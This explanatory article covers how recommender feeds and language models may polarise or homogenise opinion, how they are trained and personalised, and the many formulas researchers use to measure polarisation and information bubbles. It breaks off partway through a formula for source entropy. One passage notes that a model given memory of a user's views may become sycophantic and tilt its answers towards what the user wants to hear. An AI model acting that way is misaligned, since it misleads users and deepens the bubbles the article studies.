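# Opinion Polarisation and Cultural Bias from AI Systems: Measuring Information Bubbles and Fair Representation

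## AI systems that select and write what people read

Opinion polarisation is the division of a population's opinions into separated or extreme positions. An AI system has a cultural bias when its outputs are systematically closer to the values, knowledge or customs of some cultures than to those of others. Researchers link both to two kinds of AI system. A recommender system selects and orders posts that people have already written. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini, writes a new answer to each request.

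Recommenders still bring news to far more people than chatbots do. The Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report (2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that social media and video networks had become the most widely used route to news. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% of respondents used them, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute report, found that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. But people use chatbots differently from feeds. Among those who use them for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask whether a source is reliable, so the model helps interpret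 the news as well as deliver it.

### How a recommender orders posts

A large platform holds too many posts to score them all each time someone opens the app, so its recommender first selects a smaller set of candidates. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed this process for X, formerly Twitter, from code the company released in 2023. The first step selected about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A second model then estimated how likely the user was to like, repost or reply to each one, actions that platforms call engagement.

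These estimates are based mostly on past behaviour. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes the method as, in essence, predicting how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. Users are considered similar if they have engaged with similar posts. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. A system can end up using such records to sort people by age, gender or race, even if nobody asked for those details.

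The recommender then multiplies each estimated probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

X's 2023 code weighted a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1.0 and a like at 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. The table applies both reply weights to two invented posts and keeps the other weights unchanged.

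| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, starts discussions | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.205 | 0.120 |
| B, easy to like | 20% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.164 | 0.155 |

Post A ranks higher under the old weight and post B ranks higher under the new one, although the users have not changed. Changing the weights may matter less over a whole feed. Li and Gao ran their reconstruction on posts from the 2024 US election and found that new weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between unreliable and reliable sources, and could widen it. A different rule, which held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations, narrowed the gap.

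According to X's description of its feed, updated in May 2026, the score is still a weighted sum but now covers fifteen predicted actions. Blocking, muting or reporting an author has a negative weight, and a further step lowers the score of an author who appears repeatedly. Outsiders still cannot rerun the real feed. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, points out that the training data and the final model are missing. Researchers therefore depend heavily on audits, in which they feed a system controlled inputs and score the outputs.

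Companies also set different goals for their feeds, so a finding about one platform may not hold for another. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) compares platforms on four of these goals. Two bear directly on polarisation: how narrowly a feed targets individual interests and how much unfamiliar material it includes. Recommenders are also not especially good at predicting what individuals will engage with. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The essay attributes the power of these systems to their aggregate effect on large audiences.

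### How a language model is made

Developers begin by collecting text. Most of it comes from the web (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*), and they add books, encyclopaedias, academic papers and computer code. Few companies disclose the exact mixture. Dolma, a collection open to inspection, contains three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Patterns that are common or rare in the collection are likewise common or rare in the model's output, so languages and places with little text online are at a disadvantage from the start.

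Pre-training comes next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a network whose parameters, its adjustable numbers, start out random. The developers run the text through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. They then adjust the parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Enough repetitions produce a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet a dependable assistant.

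Post-training turns it into one, by teaching it to answer as people or written rules prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. Developers train the base model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, people say which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
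3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

This procedure can turn a majority preference into a nearly universal one. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of raters who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with caveats. In the usual statistical model of such choices, the difference in reward between the two answers is the logarithm of the raters' odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the model's odds of giving the direct answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A model that was at first equally likely to give either answer would reproduce the raters' 60–40 split with β at 1. With β at 0.1, its odds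 would rise to about 58 to 1, and 98% of its answers would be direct, even though 40% of the raters preferred caveats.

Some of the preference data used to train language models now comes from other models instead of people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the post-training of OLMo 3, an openly documented model. For 125,000 of its comparison pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. In other cases, developers use a language model to judge which answer is better. This is cheap at scale, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that it may pass on the judge's biases. If several companies rely on the same judges, their products could come to favour the same kinds of answers.

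Up to this point every user gets the same model. Personal history usually enters later, as text in the context window, which holds the user's request and any other material the company supplies for the model to use in its answer. Gârbacea describes how a system can add a user's past conversations or stated preferences there without changing the model's parameters. ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024, at first mainly for things users asked it to keep. Since April 2025 a background process has also drawn on their past chats, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a version that revises its notes over time. In one of the company's examples, a user known to like photography and quiet dinners asks for help with a trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general tourist itinerary, and with memory it suggests wildlife parks and sit-down restaurants.

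A person's political views could reach a model by the same route. A model given notes about someone's views may become sycophantic, shifting its answers towards what the user seems to believe or want to hear. User data can also affect the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* explains that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the relevant setting is on. Any resulting change affects everyone who uses those models.

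### Fragmentation and homogenisation

The older of two fears about these systems is that personalised selection drives people apart. In *Republic.com* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who could pick all their news in advance would hear mainly from those who already agreed with them, share fewer experiences with other citizens, and drift towards more extreme positions. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser focused instead on selection by software. Search engines and social networks were already choosing what to show each user, and most users could not see what had been left out. Later writers generally use "filter bubble" for narrowing by an algorithm and "echo chamber" for narrowing through ties among like-minded people. Gârbacea thinks personalised chatbots could go further than feeds, because they also analyse and summarise what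 they find.

A newer and opposite concern is that AI will make human writing and thinking more alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that this may happen because large numbers of people now put their questions to a handful of models. They attribute the effect partly to next-token prediction, which favours likely continuations over unusual ones, and partly to a feedback loop in which people absorb the models' habits of expression and pass them on. They expect people to converge on the norms of the English-speaking world, the Global North and the better-off, rather than on a neutral middle, because the training text leans towards those groups.

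Switching to another company's chatbot may offer little protection from AI influence on a user's opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how 4,088 conversations with six models changed people's views on twelve topics, and found no significant overall difference between the models on any topic. This does not prove that the models' effects are identical, but users' opinions moved in much the same way even though they rated some models far more accurate and enjoyable than others.

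Reducing polarisation can also reduce the variety of people's views. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated group discussions with a language model taking part. The model had its strongest effect when the researchers tailored it to the user's profile. When they instructed it to be neutral, it pulled like-minded groups back from the more extreme views towards the middle. Because the groups were simulated, the size of these effects among real people remains uncertain.

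Both processes could also happen at once. The total variance of a population's opinions equals the variance within its groups plus the variance between them. If chatbots adapted to the typical view of each political camp and not to each person, members of a camp might grow more alike while the camps moved further apart. A study that measured only the total variance could miss both changes.

### Distributions, effects and distances

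Studies of either fear compare distributions of answers, which show what share of people, or of a model's repeated responses, gave each answer. The mean is a distribution's centre, and the standard deviation measures its spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Researchers also express effects in standard deviations to compare studies that used different scales. If people rate an opposing party from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a new feed raises the average rating by 2 points, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. If the ratings are bell-shaped, the average person on the new feed would rate the party higher than about 54% of people on the old one.

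To show that a feed caused a change in its users, researchers need to randomly assign some people to a new feed and others to a control group that keeps the old one, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which the control group kept the platform's standard recommendations while the experimenter altered the personalisation for treated users. Comparing heavy and light users would give much weaker evidence, because people with strong opinions may seek out certain feeds in the first place. Experiments on individuals may not predict what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, because the treated users still live among people whose feeds have not changed.

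Chance always leaves some uncertainty in an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how much. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For an estimated effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 with 1,000 people in each group, and from about −0.18 to 0.38 with 100 in each. The second interval is compatible with no effect, a modest harm or a sizeable benefit, so the result is inconclusive, and it would be a mistake to report it as proof that the feed does nothing.

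The Wasserstein distance is a common way to compare the full distribution of a model's answers with that of a population's. It is the smallest total of probability mass times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose a population's answers are 50% disagree, 30% neutral and 20% agree, while a model's are 20% disagree, 30% neutral and 50% agree. Moving 30% of the model's answers two steps, from agree to disagree, makes the distributions match, so the distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 steps. Researchers often divide by the length of the scale, here two steps, so that the largest possible value is 1. In this example, the result is 0.3.

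For longer scales there is a shortcut through running totals. If F(k) and G(k) are the shares of answers at or below point k in the two distributions, and the scale has K points, then

W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(K−1) − G(K−1)|

In the example, the running totals are 0.5 and 0.8 for the population and 0.2 and 0.5 for the model. The two gaps of 0.3 add up to 0.6, as before.

This distance can detect differences that don't show up in an average. A population split evenly between "disagree" and "agree" has the same mean as one where everyone is neutral, yet the Wasserstein distance between them is one full step, or 0.5 after division. The calculation requires answers that have a natural order and a spacing researchers can justify. It suits a scale of agreement, but for a question about which religion someone follows, researchers would first have to decide how far apart the religions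 are.

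## Opinion polarisation and how it is measured

Researchers agree that polarisation is highest when half the population holds one extreme opinion and half holds the opposite one, and lowest when everyone holds the same opinion. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) find no agreed way to rank populations between these two cases. Nearly all real populations fall between them, so two careful studies of the same feed can reach opposite conclusions because they measure polarisation differently.

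Disciplines also use the word "polarisation" differently. Psychologists speak of "group polarisation" when discussion makes like-minded people more extreme, a drift that worried Sunstein. In this sense, a town whose residents all moved to the same extreme would have polarised, but most political scientists would call that a consensus because the residents agree. Political scientists also distinguish mass polarisation, among the general public, from elite polarisation, among politicians, activists and prominent journalists.

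### Nine senses of the word

In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) sorted the uses of "polarisation" they found in the literature into nine senses and suggested a measure for each. They treat opinions on one issue as a histogram, where each bar shows the number of people at one point on the scale.

| Sense | A population is more polarised when… | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|
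| Spread | its two most extreme members stand further apart | Highest opinion minus lowest |
| Dispersion | people in general stand further from the average | Average distance from the mean |
| Coverage | opinions fill less of the scale | Share of the scale that is empty |
| Regionalisation | more empty stretches separate the opinions people hold | Number of gaps |
| Community fracturing | it divides into more groups | Number of groups |
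| Distinctness | its groups overlap less | Overlap between the groups' histograms |
| Group divergence | the groups' typical opinions are further apart | Distance between group averages |
| Group consensus | members of each group agree more with one another | Average deviation within groups |
| Size parity | its groups are closer to equal in size | Differences in group size |

Spread depends only on the lowest and highest answers. In a large survey with a scale from 0 to 10, someone will usually choose 0 and someone else 10, which puts spread at its maximum whatever everyone else thinks. Spread is more useful when a fringe moves outwards and the rest of the population stays put. Dispersion takes everyone into account, and it can rise without any movement at the extremes.

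Under the coverage measure, polarisation is higher when opinions are less varied. Suppose people's opinions fill all ten sections of a scale, and a popular chatbot then persuades everyone to adopt one of two moderate positions, in sections 5 and 7. Eight sections are now empty, so polarisation has risen sharply by this measure, while spread and dispersion have fallen. Homogenisation can therefore register as polarisation. Coverage works for answers with no natural order, such as choices of religion, but on a continuous scale the result depends on the width of the sections.

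To measure fracturing, distinctness, divergence, consensus or size parity, a researcher has to identify groups. The researcher can treat each peak in the histogram and its slopes as a group, or use outside information such as party, region or education. The two methods can give different results. For example, a histogram with a single broad hump contains one group judging by its shape, but if Democrats make up most of the left half and Republicans most of the right, sorting the same people by party gives two groups with different average opinions.

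Groups can become more polarised without moving apart. Republicans in the US Congress voted with their party about 65% of the time from 1969 to 1976, and 90% from 2001 to 2004. Bramson and colleagues regard this mainly as a rise in group consensus, because party lines had moved little while members followed them more consistently. Size parity can also change on its own, for example when an extreme view grows from 1% of the population to a third.

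For any two of the nine senses, one can construct a case in which polarisation rises in one and stays level or falls in the other. Many political scientists look for bimodality, meaning two peaks in the histogram of opinions. Bramson and colleagues object that bimodality conflates several senses, including the number of groups, their distinctness and the distance between them.

All nine measures describe a population at one moment. To show that it is polarising, researchers must compare at least two moments, because a deeply divided country can be growing less divided. An overall trend can also hide opposite movements. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) introduces an index that measures polarisation around any point the researcher chooses. In US surveys from before and after elections, variance suggested a small fall in polarisation after each vote, but the new index showed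 that polarisation had fallen around left-wing positions and risen around right-wing ones.

### Variance and the bimodality coefficient

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is a standard measure of dispersion. If pᵢ is the share of people who hold opinion xᵢ, and m is the mean, then

variance = p₁(x₁ − m)² + p₂(x₂ − m)² + p₃(x₃ − m)² + …

When opinions are scored from 0 to 1, the variance ranges from 0 for a consensus to 0.25 for an even split between the extremes. Its weakness is that it can fall when people on each side move closer together, even if many people would call the result more polarised. Suppose five equal groups stand at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which gives a variance of 0.125. If the two lowest groups merge at 0.125 and the two highest at 0.875, they form two blocs of 40% with a smaller group between them, yet the variance falls to 0.1125. The average position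 on each side has not changed, but the differences within each bloc, which also contributed to the variance, have disappeared.

Lee and Sobel (2024), in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, reject variance for this reason. They also reject the bimodality coefficient, which researchers use to look for two peaks:

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Kurtosis uses fourth powers in the same way. It is high when a few people stand far from everyone else, and reaches its minimum of 1 when half the people hold one opinion and half hold another. *Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers compare the bimodality coefficient, which is calculated from skewness and kurtosis, with a benchmark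 of about 0.55, the value for a flat distribution. They take anything higher as a sign of two or more peaks.

The coefficient does not depend on the distance between the camps, because skewness and kurtosis divide it out. Two equal camps have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1, so they score 1 whether they stand at 0 and 1 or at 0.49 and 0.51. The coefficient does not depend on the camps' relative size either. Whenever people hold only two opinions, kurtosis equals squared skewness plus one, so a 95 to 5 split also scores 1.

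The bimodality coefficient can indicate two peaks when a distribution has only one. Di Martino and colleagues generated opinions that were most common at one end of the scale and became steadily rarer towards the other, and the coefficient classified them as strongly bimodal. If 60% of people choose the first answer on a five-point scale and 20%, 10%, 6% and 4% choose the others, the coefficient is 0.75, well above the benchmark. Lopsided distributions like this are common in real disputes, such as those over vaccination, where one side is much larger.

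Other measures of bimodality avoid some of these problems. Distance from unimodality is based on any rise in the histogram further out from its tallest bar. A single-peaked distribution scores zero, however lopsided it is, but the score does not depend on how far apart two peaks are. Van der Eijk's coefficient of agreement does depend on that distance, but in Di Martino and colleagues' tests it failed to flag a population with two visible peaks because the peaks were too close together.

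### The Esteban–Ray index

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray took a different approach in 1994, when they built an index from the antagonism between individuals. In their model, people feel alienated from those whose positions are far from their own, and they feel it more strongly when many others share their position. The index adds up this antagonism over every pair of groups i and j:

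ER = sum of pᵢ^(1+a) × pⱼ × |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The number a controls how much group size affects the index. When a is 0, the index is the average distance between two people picked at random, which is closely related to the Gini index of inequality. When a is above 0, large groups count for more than their share of the population.

When a is 1, merging the five groups into two blocs and a centre raises the index from 0.080 to 0.132. Before the merger, each group holds a fifth of the population, the distances between the ten pairs of groups add up to 5, and each pair counts in both directions, so the index is 2 × 5 × 0.2³ = 0.080. After the merger, the two blocs contribute 2 × 0.4³ × 0.75 = 0.096, and the pairs that include the centre contribute 0.036. When a is 0, the same merger lowers the index from 0.40 to 0.36, so the rise at a = 1 comes entirely from the extra weight on large groups.

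Esteban and Ray derived their formula from axioms, or basic requirements for any acceptable index. One is that the ranking of two populations must stay the same if both grow by the same factor. The other three describe changes that ought to increase polarisation:

1. A large group faces two small, equal groups that stand close together, and the small groups merge halfway between their positions.
2. A middle group stands between two unequal groups, already nearer to the smaller one, and moves nearer still.
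3. Two equal groups stand at the ends with a third exactly halfway between them, and people leave the middle for the ends in equal numbers.

Esteban and Ray concluded that only their formula, in which *a* is above 0 and no higher than about 1.6, met all these requirements. In *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025) found that this conclusion depended on treating people as infinitely divisible, so that a group could be smaller than one person. If groups consist of whole people, many other indices also meet the requirements.

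Their proof also shows what each axiom assumes about individuals. The growth requirement means antagonism must equal group size raised to a power, a, multiplied by some function of distance. Axiom 1 requires only that a be above 0. Axiom 2 requires each extra step of distance to add at least as much antagonism as the step before. Both plain and squared distance satisfy this. Axiom 3 limits how large a can be for a given function of distance. With squared distance, the limit rises to about 1.9. Researchers who think antagonism levels off beyond a certain distance can drop axiom 2 and keep the rest.

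This wider choice matters because the original index can, surprisingly, fall when the middle empties. If a third of the population stands at each of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the middle third then splits evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the Esteban–Ray index with a at 1 falls from 0.148 to 0.137. This happens because the formula treats the people at 0 and 0.1 as separate groups and gives no weight to how close they are. With squared distance in place of distance, the index rises from 0.111 to 0.126. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol found the same reversal in a similar case for every a of 0.3 or more, and suggest revisiting studies that used the original index and dismissed a role for polarisation. The problem is likely to be worst on fine scales, where few people have exactly the same score and the number of groups depends on rounding.

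### Newer indices

Lee and Sobel measure how close a population is to an even split between the two extremes, which everyone agrees is full polarisation. They calculate the Wasserstein distance between the actual distribution and that split, then rescale it so that 1 means fully polarised. One version of the measure uses plain distances and the other uses squared distances. In the plain version, merging groups on the same side of the centre doesn't change the score, because the groups' moves cancel out. The squared version's score does change, but it is 0.29 for a population unanimously at the midpoint and 0 for one unanimously at an extreme. Lee and Sobel defend this dependence on position by pointing out that extreme opinions are harder to change, but it conflicts with the common view that any consensus has zero polarisation.

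They applied both versions to a survey in eleven countries about compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. The United States and the United Kingdom were the most polarised, and China, India and France the least. France was more polarised than China in the plain version but less so in the squared one.

Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, define polarisation as the least effort needed to bring everyone to a single opinion. If pᵢ is the share of people who hold opinion xᵢ, the effort of bringing everyone to opinion y is the sum of pᵢ^α × |xᵢ − y|^β, and the index is the smallest value of this sum across all choices of y. The exponent α sets the influence of group size, and β sets how much harder long moves are than short ones. When α is 1 and β is 2, the index equals the variance.

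These settings can determine whether radicalisation counts as polarisation. Aranda and colleagues consider 40 people at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75. If one of the 60 moves to 1, the index rises when α is 1 and β is 2, but falls when both are 2. It falls because the larger group has lost a member and one person alone adds little to the index. In that case, the index exceeds its original value only after more than 17 people have moved, so a feed that radicalised a few users could appear to reduce polarisation.

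The table shows how the measures respond to the merger of the five groups.

| Measure | Five equal groups | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Variance | 0.125 | 0.1125 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Esteban–Ray, a = 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Esteban–Ray, a = 1 | 0.080 | 0.132 |
| Lee and Sobel, plain distance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lee and Sobel, squared distance | 0.61 | 0.65 |
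| Minimal effort, α = 2, β = 1.15 | 0.052 | 0.104 |

Expert judgement can guide the choice but doesn't settle it. Aranda and colleagues compared their index with the ratings that 60 polarisation researchers gave to fifteen invented distributions. With the settings in the last row of the table, the index ordered about 19 in 20 pairs of distributions as the experts did. The best version of the Esteban–Ray index did equally well.

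### Several issues at once

People can also divide along the same lines on many issues. Researchers call this alignment or constraint, and usually measure it by the correlation between opinions, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when one opinion doesn't help predict the other. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries. The correlation between social and economic views was 0.54 in the United States, but the median across the 96 countries with enough data was 0.01. In most countries, then, knowing someone's views on abortion or immigration barely helps predict their views on redistribution.

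They also found that a country's rank for spread was a poor guide to its rank for bimodality or alignment. The sharpest division was over social liberalism in 31 of 47 countries in Europe and Central Asia, and over economic policy in 16 of 27 in Latin America. Iraq was at the 15th percentile for division on social issues but at the 88th for division on commitment to democracy. Researchers who used questions about American social issues to test an AI system's effect on Iraqis could easily miss Iraq's main disputes.

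The position of individual countries is less certain. When Ibrahim and colleagues estimated the spread of social liberalism in three other ways, the resulting country rankings correlated with their main ranking at only 0.47 to 0.57. Most African countries had data on only two or three of the study's five dimensions, so people within those countries might be more divided on an unmeasured issue than on the measured ones.

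### Affective polarisation

Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political group, usually measured as the gap between warmth towards one's own side and warmth towards the other. *What About Affective Polarization?* (Fiorina, 2024) describes the feeling thermometer as the primary measure. In the American National Election Study, respondents rate political figures from 0 to 100 degrees, where 50 is neutral and higher ratings are warmer. Someone who rates their own party at 80 and the other at 30 has a gap of 50 degrees.

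The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party doesn't show whether they dislike their opponents. Someone who rates their own party 90 and the other 50 has the same gap as someone who rates them 50 and 10, but only the second person feels cold towards the other side. The gap can also widen because people have grown fonder of their own party. Studies that report the two ratings separately avoid this ambiguity.

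Social-distance questions ask about personal relationships, for example whether respondents would be comfortable if their child married a supporter of the other party. The review *Affective polarization in Europe* traces them to Almond and Verba's 1963 study, which asked such questions in the UK, Germany and Italy. The Polarization Research Lab, summarising a study by James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky, lists two further kinds of measure, which are trust in the other party and whether respondents associate it with traits such as honesty or selfishness. Their study also examined the difficulty of knowing whom people have in mind when they rate "the other party", since someone may detest its leaders but get on well with neighbours who vote for it.

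With more than two parties, researchers must also decide which ones to include and how to weight them. Suppose a voter rates their own party at 80, an allied party with 36% of the vote at 60, and a fringe party with 4% at 5. The gap is 47.5 degrees if the other two parties count equally, but 25.5 if they are weighted by vote share. *Establishing the Construct and Predictive Validity of Brief Measures of Affective Polarization* (2025) points out that asking about every party is often impractical, since a survey may need to cover thirteen or more.

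The review *Measuring affective polarization* (2026) finds considerable uncertainty about the best method even after nearly fifteen years of research, and warns that seemingly innocuous choices matter. Some researchers have tried to measure more than warmth. In *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, Campos and Federico (2025) developed nine questions covering three components: seeing opponents as alien, disliking them, and judging them immoral. *Beyond Valence*, which reports surveys in the Netherlands, the UK and the US, found that thermometers measure how positive or negative feelings are but not how stirred up people feel. How stirred up people felt was often more strongly associated with political engagement and extreme views. If a feed made users angrier about a party they already rated at 0, their rating could not fall any further to reflect it.

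### How dislike can grow without disagreement

In the United States, dislike between supporters of opposing parties has risen more clearly than disagreement over policy. Lee and Sobel's review describes broad agreement that Americans have sorted themselves more neatly into parties and that each party's supporters view the other's more negatively. Evidence that opinions on individual issues have spread out is much weaker. One study they cite found no increase in the variance of answers to 67 policy questions asked between 1956 and 2012. Another, covering 1972 to 1994, found polarisation only on abortion. However, opinions on different issues did become more correlated between 2004 and 2016.

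Both findings can be true when people sort themselves into parties by opinion. Suppose half of a country supports a policy, half opposes it, and nobody changes their mind. At first, each of two equal parties contains as many supporters of the policy as opponents. People then switch parties until 90% of one party supports the policy and 90% of the other opposes it. The variance, the bimodality coefficient and the Esteban–Ray index for the whole population do not change. But the chance that two people drawn at random, one from each party, disagree about the policy rises from 50% to 82%, so supporters of each party have more reason to expect disagreement from the other.

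Dislike can also grow without sorting. People may come to care more about their party as an identity, or may overestimate how far the other side's views are from theirs. When they rate a party as a whole, they may also be reacting to politicians, whose positions have diverged since the 1970s. A recommender could encourage any of these by showing people more insults from opponents or more of the other party's least typical members, which would increase affective polarisation even if nobody's views on taxes or immigration changed.

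### What a study must state before it says that an AI system polarises

To measure polarisation, a study needs to compare full distributions of opinion, or report effects separately for people who began on different sides, because an average change doesn't show whether people moved further apart. If a chatbot moves every user 5 points to the right on a 100-point scale, their average opinion changes but the differences between them stay the same. If it moves left-leaning users 5 points to the left and right-leaning users 5 points to the right, the average effect may be zero even though the two groups end up 10 points further apart.

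It should also state the following:

- **What it measured.** This may be opinions on a named issue, feelings towards a named group, or behaviour that stands in for either. Di Martino and colleagues inferred the leanings of YouTube users from the channels they commented on, which could misclassify someone who visits opponents' channels to argue. Network measures such as random walk controversy describe how people are connected, and need separate evidence about what they think.
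- **Which sense of polarisation it means, and which formula it used.** The settings belong here too, such as a in the Esteban–Ray index. Researchers should choose them before they see the results, since a different setting can reverse the direction of the effect.
- **Whose polarisation it measured.** Results for a platform's users may not apply to the whole population. If the formula requires groups, the study must also explain how it defined them.
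- **What it compared the system with.** The control group may have had another feed, or no chatbot at all.

An experiment might find that, after six weeks, the gap between Democratic and Republican users' average views on immigration was 0.1 standard deviations wider on one feed than on another. This claim is narrower than "the feed polarises its users", but other researchers can test it. It does not show whether the two groups also came to like each other less.

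## Information bubbles and how they are measured

Researchers who attribute polarisation to a feed have to measure the feed as well as people's opinions. An information bubble is a narrowed range of viewpoints reaching a person, whatever the cause. The term covers both filter bubbles, which algorithms create, and echo chambers, which form through ties between like-minded people. Selective exposure, when people choose content that agrees with their existing views, can also narrow what they see without help from an algorithm or friends.

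Researchers often blur the terms "echo chamber" and "filter bubble". *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "echo chamber" for both, partly because Sunstein later included algorithms in his account of echo chambers. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose work the review discusses, reserves the term for groups whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. Someone in such a group may read opposing views every day and dismiss them all. The review found that hardly any studies use Nguyen's definition. Studies that only record what people see can't apply it, because they don't measure whom people trust.

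Chinese researchers and officials commonly speak of an "information cocoon" (*xinxi jianfang*). The phrase comes from Sunstein. In *Conceptualizing Echo Chambers and Information Cocoons*, Liu, Schwarz and colleagues quote his 2006 description of people who hear "only what comforts us and pleases us", and use the phrase for a bubble that people make through their own choices. In Chinese usage, the algorithm often has a larger role. Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* describes a feedback loop in which a recommender offers more of what a person has already watched, and the person's reactions strengthen the pattern. The Tsinghua team studied more than 500 million records of video and news use. In their account, a user who starts with celebrities, sport and animals may end up with only a few of these topics.

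Qu and Xu (2026) studied cocoons through users' perceptions. Cocoons were deeper among people who showed cognitive bias and felt that their feeds were highly personalised, and shallower among people who felt they understood how the algorithm worked. The term now appears in Chinese regulation, and Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* reports that platforms have changed their feeds in response.

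### Separating the causes

A single narrow feed can have several causes. Suppose Maya joins a platform that suggests 20 accounts, 16 of which share her politics. She follows all 16 and two of the other four, so 16 of the 18 accounts she follows, or 89%, are like-minded. The table shows what would have happened if the suggestions had been balanced, or if she had followed all 20 accounts.

| Suggestions | Maya follows everyone | Maya follows all like-minded accounts and half of the others |
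|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 are like-minded | 50% like-minded | 67% like-minded |
| 16 of 20 are like-minded | 80% like-minded | 89% like-minded |

Balanced suggestions would have lowered the share by 22 points, and following everyone would have lowered it by 9. But starting from the balanced case, slanted suggestions alone add 30 points and her choices alone add 17. These sum to 47, but the actual rise is 39, so there is no single correct way to divide the rise between the two causes. The accounts are now also her social ties, and a researcher who mapped the network might call it an echo chamber.

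A study that begins after Maya has chosen her accounts would miss the algorithm's influence on that choice. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) cites an influential finding that individual choices limit cross-cutting content on Facebook more than ranking does. Researchers reach such conclusions by comparing the posts available from a user's connections with the posts the feed displays. If Maya's feed showed every post from her 18 accounts, this comparison would find no algorithmic effect, even though suggestions had already influenced which accounts she followed. Hartmann and colleagues note that most research has examined either selective exposure or recommenders, so it remains unclear how the two interact.

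### Measuring what reaches a person

The share of cross-cutting content is the simplest measure. Researchers estimate the political position of each user and source, label sources as like-minded, cross-cutting or neither, and count how much the user saw from each type. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) used a Facebook classifier that scored US users from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The study treated users above 0.5 as conservative and the rest as liberal. It gave pages and groups the average score of their audience, and classed them as liberal at 0.4 or below and conservative at 0.6 or above.

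The measured share of cross-cutting content depends on which content is included in the total. If half of a feed is like-minded, 15% is cross-cutting and 35% is neither, the cross-cutting share is 15% of everything but 23% of the content from sources with a clear lean. Labels based on the source also ignore what a post is about, so a conservative's post about gardening counts as cross-cutting when it appears in a liberal's feed. Contact with the other side may also be hostile. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* cites research on Twitter in which people engaged a good deal with political opponents, but often negatively.

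Source entropy measures how evenly someone's reading is spread over different sources. If pᵢ is the share that comes from source i, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …)

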